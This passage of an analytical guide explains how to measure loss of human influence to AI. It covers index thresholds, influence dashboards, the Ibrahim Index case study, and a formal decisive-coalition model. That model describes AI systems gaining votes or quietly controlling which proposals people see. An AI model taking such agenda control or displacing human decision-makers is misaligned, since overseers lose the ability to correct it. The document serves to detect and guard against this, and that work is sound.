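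The mandatory tests were different for fiscal year 2025, when MCC required a country to pass Control of Corruption, with no alternative, and either Political Rights or Civil Liberties. Rwanda failed under those rules too. According to MCC's *Rwanda FY25*, it passed half the indicators and the corruption test but not the democratic rights test.

The development news outlet Devex reported that the changes loosened key criteria, notably on corruption. A test against the median fails about half of each income group by construction, so adding a second way to pass lets more countries through. Center for Global Development's *A Quick Look at MCC's New Scorecards* finds a substantial rise in the pass rate among the richest candidates. It also reports a good reason for the change. Development experts had long complained that so much depended on imprecise data from perception surveys. But the new Personal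 Freedom test also draws on largely perception-based sources, so it has the same problem.

The "or" in the third condition is the hurdle's weak point for protecting influence, because it again lets one dimension make up for another. Government Accountability is the indicator closest to political influence, since it covers free elections, political pluralism and freedom from domination by the military or economic oligarchies. Yet a country can fail it and still clear the hurdle by having little corruption, as Rwanda did. So could the automated state that Kulveit and colleagues describe, where petty corruption falls as citizens lose control.

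Control of Corruption is also a relative test, so if corruption worsened everywhere, about half the countries would still pass. The fixed minimums for Personal Freedom and Government Accountability would show a shared decline if the underlying scores captured it.

The scorecard informs the MCC board's decision but does not determine it. The board also considers gaps and delays in the data, the funds available, and American business and foreign policy interests. MCC says the board will not consider a country for a compact if it fails the freedom hurdle. The Center for Global Development observes that "the vast majority" of the countries chosen over the years had passed their scorecards, which implies that a few had not.

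### Setting a threshold for influence

A threshold can set a floor on the level of influence, a limit on its total decline, or both. If influence falls by 0.03 a year from 0.60, a floor of 0.40 takes effect in the seventh year, while a limit of 0.10 on the total decline takes effect in the fourth. The limit is more valuable still for a country that starts at 0.90, which could otherwise lose more than half its influence before reaching the floor. A floor is still necessary because a country that starts at 0.35 may already be in danger without any decline.

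The decline has to be measured from a fixed year or from the country's best past result. If it were measured from the previous year, a steady fall of 0.03 a year would never exceed a limit of 0.05. The best past result is probably too high, because it is the highest of many noisy readings. Averaging over three years reduces that error.

A floor is easier to argue about when it is tied to something people can do than when it is a number on an abstract scale. In the test that plants errors among an AI system's benefit decisions, 0.40 would mean that officials catch and correct 400 of every 1,000 planted errors. The builder can then ask whether an office that misses the other 600 still controls its decisions.

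Small differences near a pass threshold need careful interpretation. In 2026, Burkina Faso missed the minimum for Personal Freedom by 0.9 points out of 60. It passed the workforce training indicator with 14.54% of people enrolled, while Benin failed with 14.50%, because the median was 14.52%. A single indicator among the 22 rarely decides the overall outcome, but a veto can always decide it.

Suppose the standard error of an influence score is 0.03. A measured score of 0.42 then leaves about a one in four chance that the true level is below a floor of 0.40, if every level was equally plausible beforehand. Whether to raise the alarm depends on which mistake would be worse. If F is the cost of a false alarm and D the cost of missing a real breach, the builder should issue a warning when

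P(true score is below the floor) > F / (F + D)

If a missed breach is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the right side is 0.10, and the warning should start at a measured score of about 0.44. The more likely a loss is to be permanent, the larger D becomes and the higher the warning line should be. For a limit on decline, both the first and last scores contain error, so the standard error of the change is about 0.042. If nothing had changed, a limit tighter than 0.07 would produce false alarms more than 5% of the time.

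Several levels of warning make the exact position of any one line less important. Here is one possible set for the worked example:

| Level | Condition | Year reached | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | More than 0.07 below the base year | 3 | The publisher reports the fall beside the headline score |
| Warning | Below 0.50 | 4 | Independent reviewers examine the cause |
| Veto | Below 0.40 | 7 | No favourable overall verdict |

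This gives people three years between the warning and the veto to act while they still have some influence. MCC has a modest version of such a scale. Countries that fall short of the requirements for a compact but show a significant commitment to meeting them can receive smaller "threshold programs".

Someone must also have the authority to change the thresholds. In MCC's case, Congress set the broad criteria by law, and the agency chooses the indicators and passing scores. The agency accepts public comments for 30 days after publishing the method, and it says that yearly revisions keep the data in line with the law and with "administration priorities". This arrangement is ordinary for an aid agency but would be a poor one for an index of human influence, because a government with falling scores would have a strong incentive to lower the threshold or replace the indicator just before the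 veto took effect.

A body that the government being scored can't appoint or dismiss should therefore set the thresholds. Any change should take effect only after a year or two, and the publisher should report results under both the old and the new rules during that time. Lowering a threshold should also require stronger agreement than raising one, because a mistaken decision to lower it does more harm.

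### Arbitrary lines and losses above them

The most common complaint about thresholds, that they are arbitrary, is true. With a floor of 0.40, a country scoring 0.41 passes and one scoring 0.39 fails, although nobody could notice the difference in people's lives. But a single score also depends on somebody's choice of weights and formula, and most readers never see how large a gain in one component is needed to offset a loss in another. They can see a floor of 0.40 and argue that it should be 0.50.

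The builder can also check how much the result depends on the choice of floor. In the tenth year of the worked example, every floor above 0.30 produces a veto, so people who disagree about whether to set it at 0.35 or 0.55 still reach the same verdict. If a small shift in the floor changes the result for many countries, the publisher should report those countries' results as uncertain.

Thresholds can also distort incentives. A government just below the threshold has a strong reason to improve, while one far below or safely above it has little. Rwanda could have raised its Government Accountability score from 14.8 to 16.8 without changing its scorecard. Publishing each score's distance from the threshold gives some credit for such progress. It also distinguishes Rwanda's 22.7 on Personal Freedom from Afghanistan's 7.3, where a scorecard would mark both simply as "fail".

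The more serious objection is that gains in welfare can still hide a fall in influence that stays above the floor, such as one from 0.60 to 0.41. A limit of 0.10 on the total decline would catch this fall when influence reached 0.49. Using a formula that allows less compensation above the floor also helps. With income and health at 0.90 and influence at 0.41, the harmonic mean of two equally weighted blocks, welfare and influence, is 0.56, down from 0.60.

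## Building a dashboard that shows influence separately

A threshold on influence does little good if nobody looks at the influence score. An index builder can make that score visible by publishing it beside the welfare score in a dashboard, which is a set of indicators with no single total.

### Speed and fuel

The best-known argument for dashboards comes from the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi, who led a commission on measuring social progress for the French government. Their 2009 report discusses how to present both people's current well-being and whether it can last. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, in *Quality of life assessment is too important to be left to economists*, quotes their comparison of a combined score to a car meter that adds the current speed to the fuel left in the tank.

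A meter that added speed to remaining fuel would show 110 for a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour with 10 litres left, and also for a car travelling at 60 with 50 litres left. The first driver needs a petrol station soon but couldn't tell that from the meter.

Losing influence may not make anyone's life worse today, but it leaves people less able to fix what goes wrong later. It also calls for a different response from a decline in health, because doctors and hospitals can't give citizens back a say in government.

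The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives calls the commission's failure to link well-being and sustainability the weakest feature of its report. Many cars do link fuel and driving by estimating the remaining range from the fuel level and recent consumption. That calculation works because engineers know how quickly an engine burns fuel. Nobody knows how much future health or income a country puts at risk with each point of influence it loses, so dashboard builders have no comparable formula for combining influence with health or income.

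### The UN's 31 indicators

In May 2025 the UN Secretary-General appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP to recommend broader measures of progress. The economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig chaired it, and Stiglitz was a member. The UN released the group's report, *Counting What Counts* (2026), on 7 May 2026. In *Secretary-General's High-Level Expert Group sets out a set of indicators* (2026), the UN described the report as the first global blueprint for assessing progress in a way that complements GDP. *Counting What Counts* proposes a dashboard with four parts.

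| Part | Number of indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Deaths in conflict, discrimination, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | Household income, healthy life expectancy, loneliness |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Income inequality, women's pay relative to men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Trust in other people, natural assets |

None of the 31 indicators measures whether people can affect what their government does. The group's definition of human rights includes civic and political rights, but its two human rights indicators cover discrimination and violence by intimate partners. The indicators closest to political influence measure whether people were satisfied with their last experience of public services and whether they have confidence in the civil services. Both could improve in the automated state that Kulveit and colleagues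 describe, where services get better as citizens lose control. The satisfaction data also cover only 18% of countries, and the confidence data only 56%.

The 2009 commission listed political voice and governance among its eight dimensions of well-being. The new group warns that concentrated wealth limits the voice of ordinary people and that technology can concentrate political power, but it restricted the dashboard to outcomes and classed inclusive governance as an "enabler" of well-being. Many participants in its consultations also cautioned against politically sensitive or methodologically contested indicators.

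Leaving out enablers makes the dashboard easier to interpret, but the group doesn't apply this rule consistently. It includes trust and natural assets because they help sustain future well-being. People's ability to correct bad decisions belongs on the dashboard for the same reason. The group also wants separate indicators of environmental limits to prevent a "sustainability mirage", in which growing economic or human capital masks ecological damage. Rising income and health can mask a loss of influence in the same way.

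The group recommends developing a few headline scores to publish beside GDP, but its members couldn't agree on any. Combining income with inequality, for example, requires a judgement about how much inequality matters, and the group says different assumptions can produce very different results. One of its two illustrations adjusts household income up or down according to inequality. The other makes the same adjustment, then reduces the result if health, environmental quality or another dimension falls short of a benchmark such as the median. Anyone adding influence to the second version would need to fix that benchmark in a base year, so that a decline in influence shared by every country still lowered their scores.

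*A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* defends the decision not to propose a single index, on the grounds that it reflects real difficulties with weights and substitution. Enrico Giovannini, one of its authors, was also a member of the UN group. The UN held informal consultations in June 2026 on the scope of the negotiations to follow, so governments may still change the list. The expert group wants each country to set up its own version by 2027, adapted to national priorities, so a country could add an influence panel.

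### What an influence panel could contain

The panel should measure meaningful agency, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines as people's practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. This doesn't require people to supervise every action.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for the economy, culture and the state. The table lists the main ones and household spending, which they use to describe today's economy.

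| Area | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP | Data available |
| Economy | Household spending as a share of GDP | Data available |
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | Proposal |
| Economy | Share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make | Proposal |
| Economy | AI spending without human supervision | Proposal |
| Culture | Share of widely consumed content that people mainly create | Proposal |
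| Culture | Extent and depth of relationships between people and AI systems | Proposal |
| State | Complexity of legislation | Public texts, but no standard measure |
| State | AI's role in legal processes, policymaking and security forces | Proposal |
| State | Whether democratic procedures affect outcomes | Partly covered by expert ratings such as V-Dem's |

Household spending makes up about 70% of American GDP. Suppose GDP triples while that share falls to 35%. With a constant population, people consume 50% more, but their purchases direct only about a third of the economy. A dashboard would show the rise in consumption on a welfare panel and the fall in households' share on an influence panel. Statistical offices could publish this comparison today.

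Most of the other economic and cultural measures track AI adoption, which can rise without any loss of human influence. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open question how to tell AI that strengthens people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. They also ask at what point a loss becomes critical. Until researchers can answer these questions, adoption figures belong in a background table, not in the influence score.

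Two of their other suggestions could give earlier warning. Developers could test how well new models write persuasive prose, sway people's emotions or create new ideologies, which would show the models' potential for cultural influence before anyone used it. Analysts could also track AI's role in lobbying and financial regulation, because economic power becomes political power through them.

Two related projects focus on who gains power. *Tracking AI Influence* is a public website that gathers indicators of AI's growing influence across economic, cultural and social systems, along with news about gradual disempowerment. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes an aggregate measure of how much power different actors have to shape AI, but its concepts still need to be turned into indicators. Both projects could help explain a fall in human influence, but neither replaces a direct test of what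 people can still change.

### Counting who can settle a decision

Moon and Boudreaux, researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, propose measuring which groups can settle a decision. Their paper, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), builds on social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions. A decisive coalition is a group that can settle an outcome whatever everyone else wants, and it is minimal if losing any one member would end that power. They would track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

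Suppose a committee of five officials adopts rules on welfare benefits by simple majority. Any three of them can adopt a rule, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all made up entirely of people. The table shows what happens under four other arrangements.

| Who decides | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | Coalitions without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five officials | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Three officials | 3 | 2 | 3 |
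| Three officials and two AI systems | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Two officials and three AI systems | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Five officials, after an AI system selects the proposals | 10 | 4 | 0 |

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways people lose power, and each appears in the table. Cutting the committee to three officials is disenfranchisement, because fewer people decide. Giving votes to AI systems is AI enfranchisement. With two AI systems on the committee, the number and size of the minimal coalitions don't change, but the officials can win without AI support only if all three agree. If the two systems always vote the same way, they need only one official to win. Three AI systems can decide without any official.

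The last row shows agenda control, in which an AI system has no vote but chooses the options that people see. An analyst who looked only at the final vote would find the same ten all-human coalitions as in the first row. The loss appears only if the analyst asks who can get a new proposal adopted, because every successful coalition then has to include the AI system. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three mechanisms, since people don't know about the options they never see.

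*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats the overall behaviour of an AI system as a voting rule and proposes measuring how far it meets the standard requirements for such rules. One of these, non-imposition, requires that every option could win if people's preferences supported it. If an AI system always removes the same six of ten proposals, people can bring about only four, so a simple measure would give a score of 0.40. Calculating this requires a list of the proposals from before the AI system made its selection, so an institution that wants to detect agenda control should keep one.

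The model's end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. If that coalition has only one member, that member is a dictator, in the terminology of *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016). But a five-person committee that requires unanimity also has just one minimal coalition, so a dashboard should report who belongs to the coalitions as well as how many there are.

For high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure, Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in decisive coalitions. They leave the exact levels to policymakers, who should consider legitimacy and whether people could reverse the arrangement. Requiring at least one person in every decisive coalition would allow the committee with two AI systems but not the one with three. Requiring a human majority in every decisive coalition would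 rule out both, because two AI systems and one official are enough to win.

These counts are easy to make wherever an institution has written voting rules, but they can hide a lack of real control, because an official who approves whatever the AI system recommends still counts as a member. The RAND interview suggests three practical measures that could expose this: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI system's authority covers. Agencies that keep suitable logs could calculate all three. The "agency audits" that the RAND team wants governments and companies to use are still in development.

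Override rates are hard to interpret without knowing the AI system's error rate. Suppose officials override 8% of recommendations in the first year and 2% ten years later, and that they override only real errors. If the system's error rate fell from 10% to 2.5%, officials still correct 80% of its mistakes. If the error rate stayed at 10%, they now correct only 20%. A dashboard should therefore publish the override rate beside the result of a test that plants known errors.

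### Designing the dashboard step by step

The first step is to sort the indicators into a welfare panel and an influence panel. A good test is whether an indicator would improve in a state that served its citizens well but no longer answered to them. Satisfaction with public services would improve, so it belongs in the welfare panel. The share of planted errors that officials catch and correct would fall, so it belongs in the influence panel.

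Each area of influence then needs its own line. The table does this for the worked example, using invented figures for the three areas that average 0.30.

| Panel | Area | Base year | Ten years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Income | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.30 |
| Welfare | Health | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.30 |
| Influence | Economy | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Influence | Culture | 0.60 | 0.35 | −0.25 |
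| Influence | State | 0.60 | 0.15 | −0.45 |

Even a separate influence score of 0.30 would hide how little control people still have over the state. If the builder wants one colour for the influence panel, it should be the colour of the worst area.

The dashboard should have no overall colour. An overall green, amber or red is a composite index with three possible values, and it needs an aggregation rule like any other. Suppose green means that most lines have improved. The table has two improvements and three declines, so the dashboard would not be green. If the builder added education and safety to the welfare panel and both had improved, the dashboard would turn green without any change in influence.

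Next, the builder should measure change from a fixed base year and show it beside the current level. The level alone doesn't distinguish a country that has been at 0.60 for decades from one that has just fallen there from 0.90, and the change alone makes a country stuck at 0.10 look safe. Many dashboards instead use arrows to show change since the previous year. With the measurement error assumed in the previous section, an arrow that moved only for statistically clear changes would probably point sideways in most years of the decade in which influence halved.

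Readers also need to know whether a change is real. To help with this, publishers could follow the minimum reporting standard that the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP proposes for its own dashboard. It requires them to give each indicator's trend, definition, source and reference period, and to document breaks in the series and other known limitations. A government that redefined influence halfway through the decade would have to disclose the new definition next to the graph.

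The fourth step is to write an alarm rule before seeing the data. The thresholds can follow the approach in the previous section, but having several indicators makes false alarms more likely. If the influence panel has six indicators and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one will go off by mistake in about 26% of years, and people would soon learn to ignore it. Requiring two indicators to cross their thresholds in the same year cuts the rate of false alarms to about 3%, but it could miss a collapse in an area with only one indicator. Requiring the same indicator to cross its threshold two years in a row cuts the rate to about 1.5%, if errors are independent between years, but delays the alarm by a year. The two-year rule is better for a panel that covers three different areas, though a very large fall should trigger the alarm at once.

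Old data can delay the alarm more than the rule does. The UN group reports that several of its indicators typically lag by two to four years. In the worked example, influence drops below 0.40 in the seventh year. With a three-year lag, readers would learn of it in the tenth year, when influence had already fallen to 0.30. Tests inside institutions, such as planting errors or counting overrides, could produce results every quarter, so a builder should prefer them for the alarm even if they cover fewer countries.

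Finally, a named body must have a duty to respond. The UN group finds that alternatives to GDP last when governments build them into budgets and routine operations. It cites the Netherlands, where the government reports on broad well-being to parliament, and the well-being budgets of Ireland and New Zealand. A parliamentary committee could have 90 days to publicly explain an alarm about lost influence and either propose a remedy or give its reasons for doing nothing. An independent organisation should set the thresholds and publish the data.

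The responding body also needs to know whether people could still reverse the loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates the current level of agency from the probability that people will keep or regain it. Two offices with the same influence score can differ greatly in that probability. One may have trained staff who could take over from its AI systems within a week, while the other dismissed its experts years ago. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. An office could test this with a yearly drill in which staff handle a sample of cases without AI, and the dashboard could report the share they complete correctly and on time.

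### How dashboards fail

Readers may add up the scores on their own even if the dashboard shows no total. In the 1970s the economist Arthur Okun added the unemployment rate to the inflation rate, and the sum became known as the "misery index". Someone who sees two welfare scores rise and one influence score fall may conclude that things improved by two to one. The builder can't prevent this but can point out the assumption about weights behind it. For the worked example, a note could explain that a weighted average shows an improvement only if influence has less than half the weight. Giving the two panels equal space also helps, because readers who count lines will otherwise favour the longer panel.

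Officials can also cite whichever indicators suit them, and a longer dashboard gives them more to choose from. If each of 31 indicators were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, a minister would have at least ten improvements to announce in about 98% of years. An automatic alarm makes this less of a problem, because the duty to respond doesn't depend on which figures the minister mentions. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP also wants civil society, universities and the media to produce their own analyses in areas such as human rights and governance, where governments may have conflicts of interest. This helps only partly, because if those organisations have lost their independence, a government can quote its best figures without much contradiction.

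A long dashboard creates another problem, because readers may miss a warning on line 27. Participants in the UN group's consultations warned that too much complexity could leave GDP as the default measure. The influence panel should therefore have about six indicators, appear on the first page and show any alarm at the top, with the detailed data in an annex. However, a short panel is easier to manipulate. If an agency knows which office will receive planted errors, it can put its best staff there. Choosing the offices at random each year makes this kind of manipulation much harder.

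The hardest objection to answer is that a single number attracts more attention than a dashboard. The UN group accepts much of this objection. A dashboard can't show whether a country is better off overall when some indicators rise and others fall, and GDP influences policy partly because it is one simple figure. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* adds that a single index would make it easier to track progress and compare countries. But people can follow more than one number. News reports routinely give economic growth, inflation and unemployment separately, and doctors report blood pressure as two figures without averaging them.

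One compromise is to publish a single score together with the contribution of each dimension. *On dashboards and indicators with TP2* (2026), from the International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP), suggests a calculation based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total among its contributors. It averages the effect of changing one dimension over every order in which the dimensions could change. In the worked example, the equally weighted geometric mean rises from 0.600 to 0.624:

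Income +0.083, health +0.083, influence −0.143, total +0.024 (rounded)

These contributions add up, unlike those in the usual breakdown of a geometric mean. They show that the small rise in the score conceals a large loss. But many people never read past the headline score to the contributions that explain it.

A better compromise is to publish a welfare score only beside an influence score. The worked example would then move from "welfare 0.60, influence 0.60" to "welfare 0.90, influence 0.30". The welfare score shouldn't include influence, because that would count the loss twice, and a pair such as 0.70 and 0.30 would still make life appear to have improved overall. This format keeps most of the simplicity of a headline score and makes the divergence obvious.

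The dashboard's weak point is that journalists can leave out the influence score, just as they often ignore UNDP's adjusted versions of the HDI. The builder can make that less likely by releasing both scores together, in the same sentence, and by not publishing a ranking based on welfare alone. When influence data arrive later, as they often do, the builder should hold back the welfare score or print it beside the latest influence score with the year clearly marked. Where no influence data exist, the influence score should read "not measured", so that nobody takes the missing number for good news.

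## Testing an index for hidden decline

A reader with a spreadsheet can check a published index for a hidden loss of influence if the publisher releases each component's scores for at least two years, along with the weights and the aggregation rule. The reader should write down which components measure influence before looking at how they changed, because it is otherwise tempting to pick the ones that happened to fall.

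### Four tests

1. **Compare directions.** Plot each dimension and the headline score from the same base year, and flag every dimension that moves the opposite way to the headline. Then do the same with the components inside each dimension.
2. **Set influence to zero.** Recalculate the latest headline score with influence at the bottom of its scale.
3. **Remove influence.** Recalculate the headline for both years without it, and share its weight among the other dimensions in proportion to their own weights.
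4. **Vary the weights and the formula.** Find the point at which the headline stops rising.

In the worked example, comparing the direction of each component with that of the index flags influence, which falls while the index rises. Setting influence to zero at the end of the decade leaves the simple average at 0.60, the same as at the start, so the average would hide even a total loss. A geometric mean passes this test because it drops to zero, but it still rises when influence only halves.

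Without influence, the headline score rises from 0.60 to 0.90. Including influence makes the rise smaller, but the score still goes up, so someone who checks only whether the country improved learns nothing from the influence data.

The weight at which the verdict flips follows from a short formula. For an arithmetic mean, let G be the average gain in the other dimensions and L the loss of influence. The headline stops rising when influence has a weight of

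w = G / (G + L)

In the example this is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.30) = 0.50. For a geometric mean, what matters is the factor g by which the other dimensions grew and the factor l by which influence shrank:

w = ln g / (ln g + ln l)

Here the other components rise by a factor of g = 1.5 and influence falls by a factor of l = 2, so the geometric index shows no change when influence has a weight of 0.37. Its actual weight is 0.33, so a small increase would turn the reported improvement into a decline. A publisher could print this kind of result beside the score, for example "This index shows an improvement unless influence has at least half the weight."

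### The handbook's uncertainty and sensitivity analysis

The OECD handbook recommends a more systematic version of the fourth test. Uncertainty analysis measures how much the results vary when the builder changes the method, and sensitivity analysis identifies which choices cause the variation. The builder lists every choice a reasonable critic might dispute, such as the indicators, the treatment of missing data, the normalisation, the weights and the aggregation rule. A computer then draws combinations of these choices at random and recalculates the index for each one, which gives every country a range of ranks instead of a single rank.

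That range can be wide. In the handbook's technology index, South Korea drops from fifth to sixteenth when a geometric mean replaces the simple average.

To summarise the effect on the whole table, the handbook uses the average shift in rank. For M countries, this is

R = (1/M) × Σ |reference rank − new rank|

This average can also hide a large change. South Korea's fall of eleven places adds less than half a place to R, because the formula divides it by 23. The builder should therefore publish the largest shift alongside the average.

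The handbook's sensitivity analysis calculates main effects as Paruolo and colleagues do, but for choices of method instead of indicators. Another measure, the total effect, also includes the variation that a choice causes only in combination with others. If the total effect is much larger than the main effect, changing one choice at a time will miss part of this variation.

Builders usually run this analysis on the ranks for a single year. To look for a hidden loss, they should run it on the change in the headline score over time. The table shows the results for the worked example, using three means and three weights for influence.

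| Mean | Weight of 1/4 | Weight of 1/3 | Weight of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | +0.15 | +0.10 | 0 |
| Geometric | +0.08 | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| Harmonic | 0 | −0.06 | −0.15 |

The headline index rises in four of the nine cases, falls in three and stays level in two. The choice of weight accounts for 51% of the variance and the choice of mean for 49%, with almost no interaction between them, so debating only which mean to use leaves out about half of what determines the result.

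A builder can also get a reassuring answer by testing too narrow a range of choices. Suppose the builder keeps the arithmetic mean and tries weights for influence between 0.20 and 0.40. The headline rises by 0.06 to 0.18 in every run, so the builder can truthfully call the improvement robust, even though influence halved. A robust rise means that the choices tested don't affect the verdict, but it isn't evidence that no dimension declined.

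### The Ibrahim Index of African Governance

The Ibrahim Index suits these tests because it covers both welfare and influence, and its components are published. The Mo Ibrahim Foundation, set up by the telecoms entrepreneur of that name, has published the index since 2007. The *2024 Ibrahim Index of African Governance* (2024) scores 54 countries from 0 to 100. It groups 322 variables into 96 indicators, 16 sub-categories and finally four categories. The table gives the African averages, with the 2014 category scores calculated from the published changes.

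| Category | 2014 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security & Rule of Law | 49.5 | 47.9 | −1.6 |
| Participation, Rights & Inclusion | 48.9 | 48.7 | −0.2 |
| Foundations for Economic Opportunity | 46.1 | 48.9 | +2.8 |
| Human Development | 48.7 | 51.6 | +2.9 |
| **Overall Governance** | **48.3** | **49.3** | **+1.0** |

The overall score matches a simple average of the four categories. Two categories moved in the opposite direction from the overall score, but the one with "participation" in its name fell by only 0.2 points. A tester who stopped here would conclude that people's influence had hardly changed.

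Within that category, Participation lost 4.5 points and Rights lost 2.8, while Women's Equality gained 6.9, so averaging them hid most of the loss before the headline score was calculated. Part of the gain in Women's Equality is a gain in influence, since women's political power and representation rose by 6.5 points. Laws on violence against women (+16.7) and public attitudes to female leaders (+14.5) contributed more. These are real improvements, but they don't restore people's freedom to hold protest meetings.

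Gains also hide losses one level further down. Accountability & Transparency fell by just 1.4 points, although institutional checks and balances lost 6.7 and the absence of undue influence lost 9.1. Better disclosure of public records (+5.9) and easier access to them (+5.1) offset much of these losses.

Three of the 16 sub-categories (Participation, Rights, and Accountability & Transparency) can represent influence in the remaining tests, because they cover elections, civil society, the media and checks on those in power. Their average fell from 45.0 to 42.1, while the other 13 rose by about 1.9 points on average.

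| Test | Worked example | Ibrahim Index |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.60 → 0.30 | 45.0 → 42.1 |
| Headline | 0.60 → 0.70 | 48.3 → 49.3 |
| Final headline with influence at zero | 0.60 | 41.4 |
| Change in headline without influence | +0.30 | +1.9 |
| Actual weight of influence | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Weight at which the headline stops rising | 0.50 | 0.39 |

If influence fell to zero, the Ibrahim Index would drop well below its 2014 level, so it would register a complete collapse. It does better than the worked example on this test mainly because the gains elsewhere were small. At the same pace of improvement, the other sub-categories would need more than fifty years to hide a total loss. A partial loss is much easier to hide. Influence could have fallen by about 8 points over the decade, nearly three times as much as it did, before the headline score stopped rising.

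The influence components would need about twice their present weight to turn the rise in the headline score into a fall. This figure depends heavily on which components count as influence. If the official category of Participation, Rights & Inclusion is used instead, the headline score still rises unless that category has at least 87% of the weight, because the category's own score barely fell. The tester therefore needs to choose the components in advance and publish the result for at least one alternative choice.

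Improvements in different areas can cancel out a loss of influence in the headline score. Scores for mobile communications rose by 19.8 points and those for internet access and computers by 16.2. If indicators are weighted equally within each sub-category, these two rises added almost 0.4 points to the headline score, while the fall in Participation took away less than 0.3. Phones and internet access can help people organise, but they don't make up for losing the right to assemble.

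### A stricter formula makes no difference here

The geometric mean of the four category averages rises by 2.0% over the decade, the same as the arithmetic mean. The scores all lie between 46 and 52, and when scores are this close together, the two formulas give nearly identical results.

The minimum doesn't show the loss either. The lowest category score rose from 46.1 for economic opportunity in 2014 to 47.9 for Security & Rule of Law in 2023, a gain of 1.8 points and more than the average gained. Among the 16 sub-categories, the lowest score rose from 34.3 for Infrastructure to 37.0 for Accountability & Transparency. Using the minimum usually prevents offsetting, but here it would have shown progress even though its 2023 value came from an influence score that had fallen.

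These calculations use continental averages, and a proper test would apply each formula to every country before averaging. They still show that a tester who tries only stricter formulas can miss a decline that is obvious from a list of the sub-categories.

The result also depends on the base year. Of the headline's one-point rise, 0.9 points came before 2019, while Participation fell faster after that. A test that starts in 2018 would show an almost flat headline and a clear loss in Participation. Testers should use at least two base years and report all the results.

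### At least 17 countries

Two published counts give a lower limit on the number of countries with a hidden loss, which can't be determined from the continental average. Overall Governance improved in 33 of the 54 countries. The Mo Ibrahim Foundation's *2024 Ibrahim Index of African Governance (2014-2023) Key findings presentation* (2024) reports that Participation declined in 38, which are home to 77.3% of Africa's population. At least 17 countries (33 + 38 − 54) must therefore have had a rising overall score and falling Participation, and the true number could be as high as 33. Some of the declines may be too small to distinguish from measurement error, so these countries are candidates for closer study.

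Ranks can also hide decline. Mauritius lost 4.0 points over the decade but fell only from first place to second, so it still looks like a success if judged by rank alone.

The foundation disclosed the divergence in its presentation. It described economic and human progress as "offset" by declines in areas such as participation, rights and security, and warned against reducing the continent to a simple average. Outsiders can check that account because the foundation publishes every sub-category. They could not have discovered the divergence from the figures 48.3 and 49.3 alone.

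### The 2026 edition

The newest edition, covering 2016 to 2025, shows the same pattern. According to EconoTimes' *Foundations for Economic Opportunity Improved in 44 African Countries* (2026), the overall score rose by 0.8 points to 50.1. Economic opportunity gained 3.7 points and human development 2.5, while security and the rule of law lost 1.7. If the overall score is still a simple average, Participation, Rights & Inclusion must have lost about 1.3.

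The Mo Ibrahim Foundation's *2026 Ibrahim Index of African Governance Index Report* (2026) attributes overall progress to economic and human gains "outweighing deterioration in security, rights and participation". Participation fell by five points, more than any other sub-category.

In an interview with Radio France Internationale, published as allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026), the foundation's executive director, Nathalie Delapalme, argues that economic and human gains can't last without progress in democratic participation, security and the rule of law, and that no trade-off between them is possible. Yet the foundation makes this trade-off every year in its headline score, where a one-point gain in economic opportunity cancels a four-point loss in Participation because a category has four times the weight of a sub-category.

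The article also reports that countries improving in all these areas advance faster, and presents this as support for her view. If "faster" refers to the overall score, the finding is partly arithmetic, because an average rises faster when more of its parts rise. Her claim needs evidence that countries with declining participation later lose their economic gains.

Delapalme counts 25 countries that are developing economically while security, the rule of law and participation get worse. EconoTimes describes the same 25 as countries where economic opportunity improved while security and the rule of law declined, and doesn't mention participation, so the figure is not a reliable count of countries with a hidden loss of influence. It also doesn't show how many of the 25 had a rising overall score. Overall scores fell in 23 countries, so at least two of the 25 must have improved overall, and possibly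 all of them did.

Burkina Faso, which had two military coups in 2022, is a case where the overall score showed the loss. It fell by nearly seven points, the largest decline on the continent. Participation, security, the rule of law and human development all deteriorated, and only the conditions for economic development improved. Because the four categories have equal weight, economic opportunity would have had to rise by roughly another 28 points to keep the overall score from falling. Comparing each category's direction with that of the overall score flags the economy here, not influence, because influence fell along with the overall score. The same formula hides losses elsewhere, but this loss was visible because almost everything got worse at once.

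Testers should avoid combining figures from different editions. The 2024 edition puts Africa's overall score for 2016 at 48.8, but the 2026 figures imply 49.3 for the same year. Taking the starting score from the 2024 edition and the final score from the 2026 edition would give a rise of 1.3 points instead of 0.8.

### The AI Power Disparity Index

The AI Power Disparity Index would track how AI shifts power between four groups: the technology sector, governments, academia and civil society. It is still a proposal, so the tests can reveal weaknesses in its design but can't yet produce a result. Its designers draw on the political scientist Robert Dahl and describe one group's power over another in six dimensions.

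| Dimension | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Bases | Resources the group could use, such as data or money |
| Means | How it uses them, for example through laws or lawsuits |
| Scope | Which of the other group's actions it can affect |
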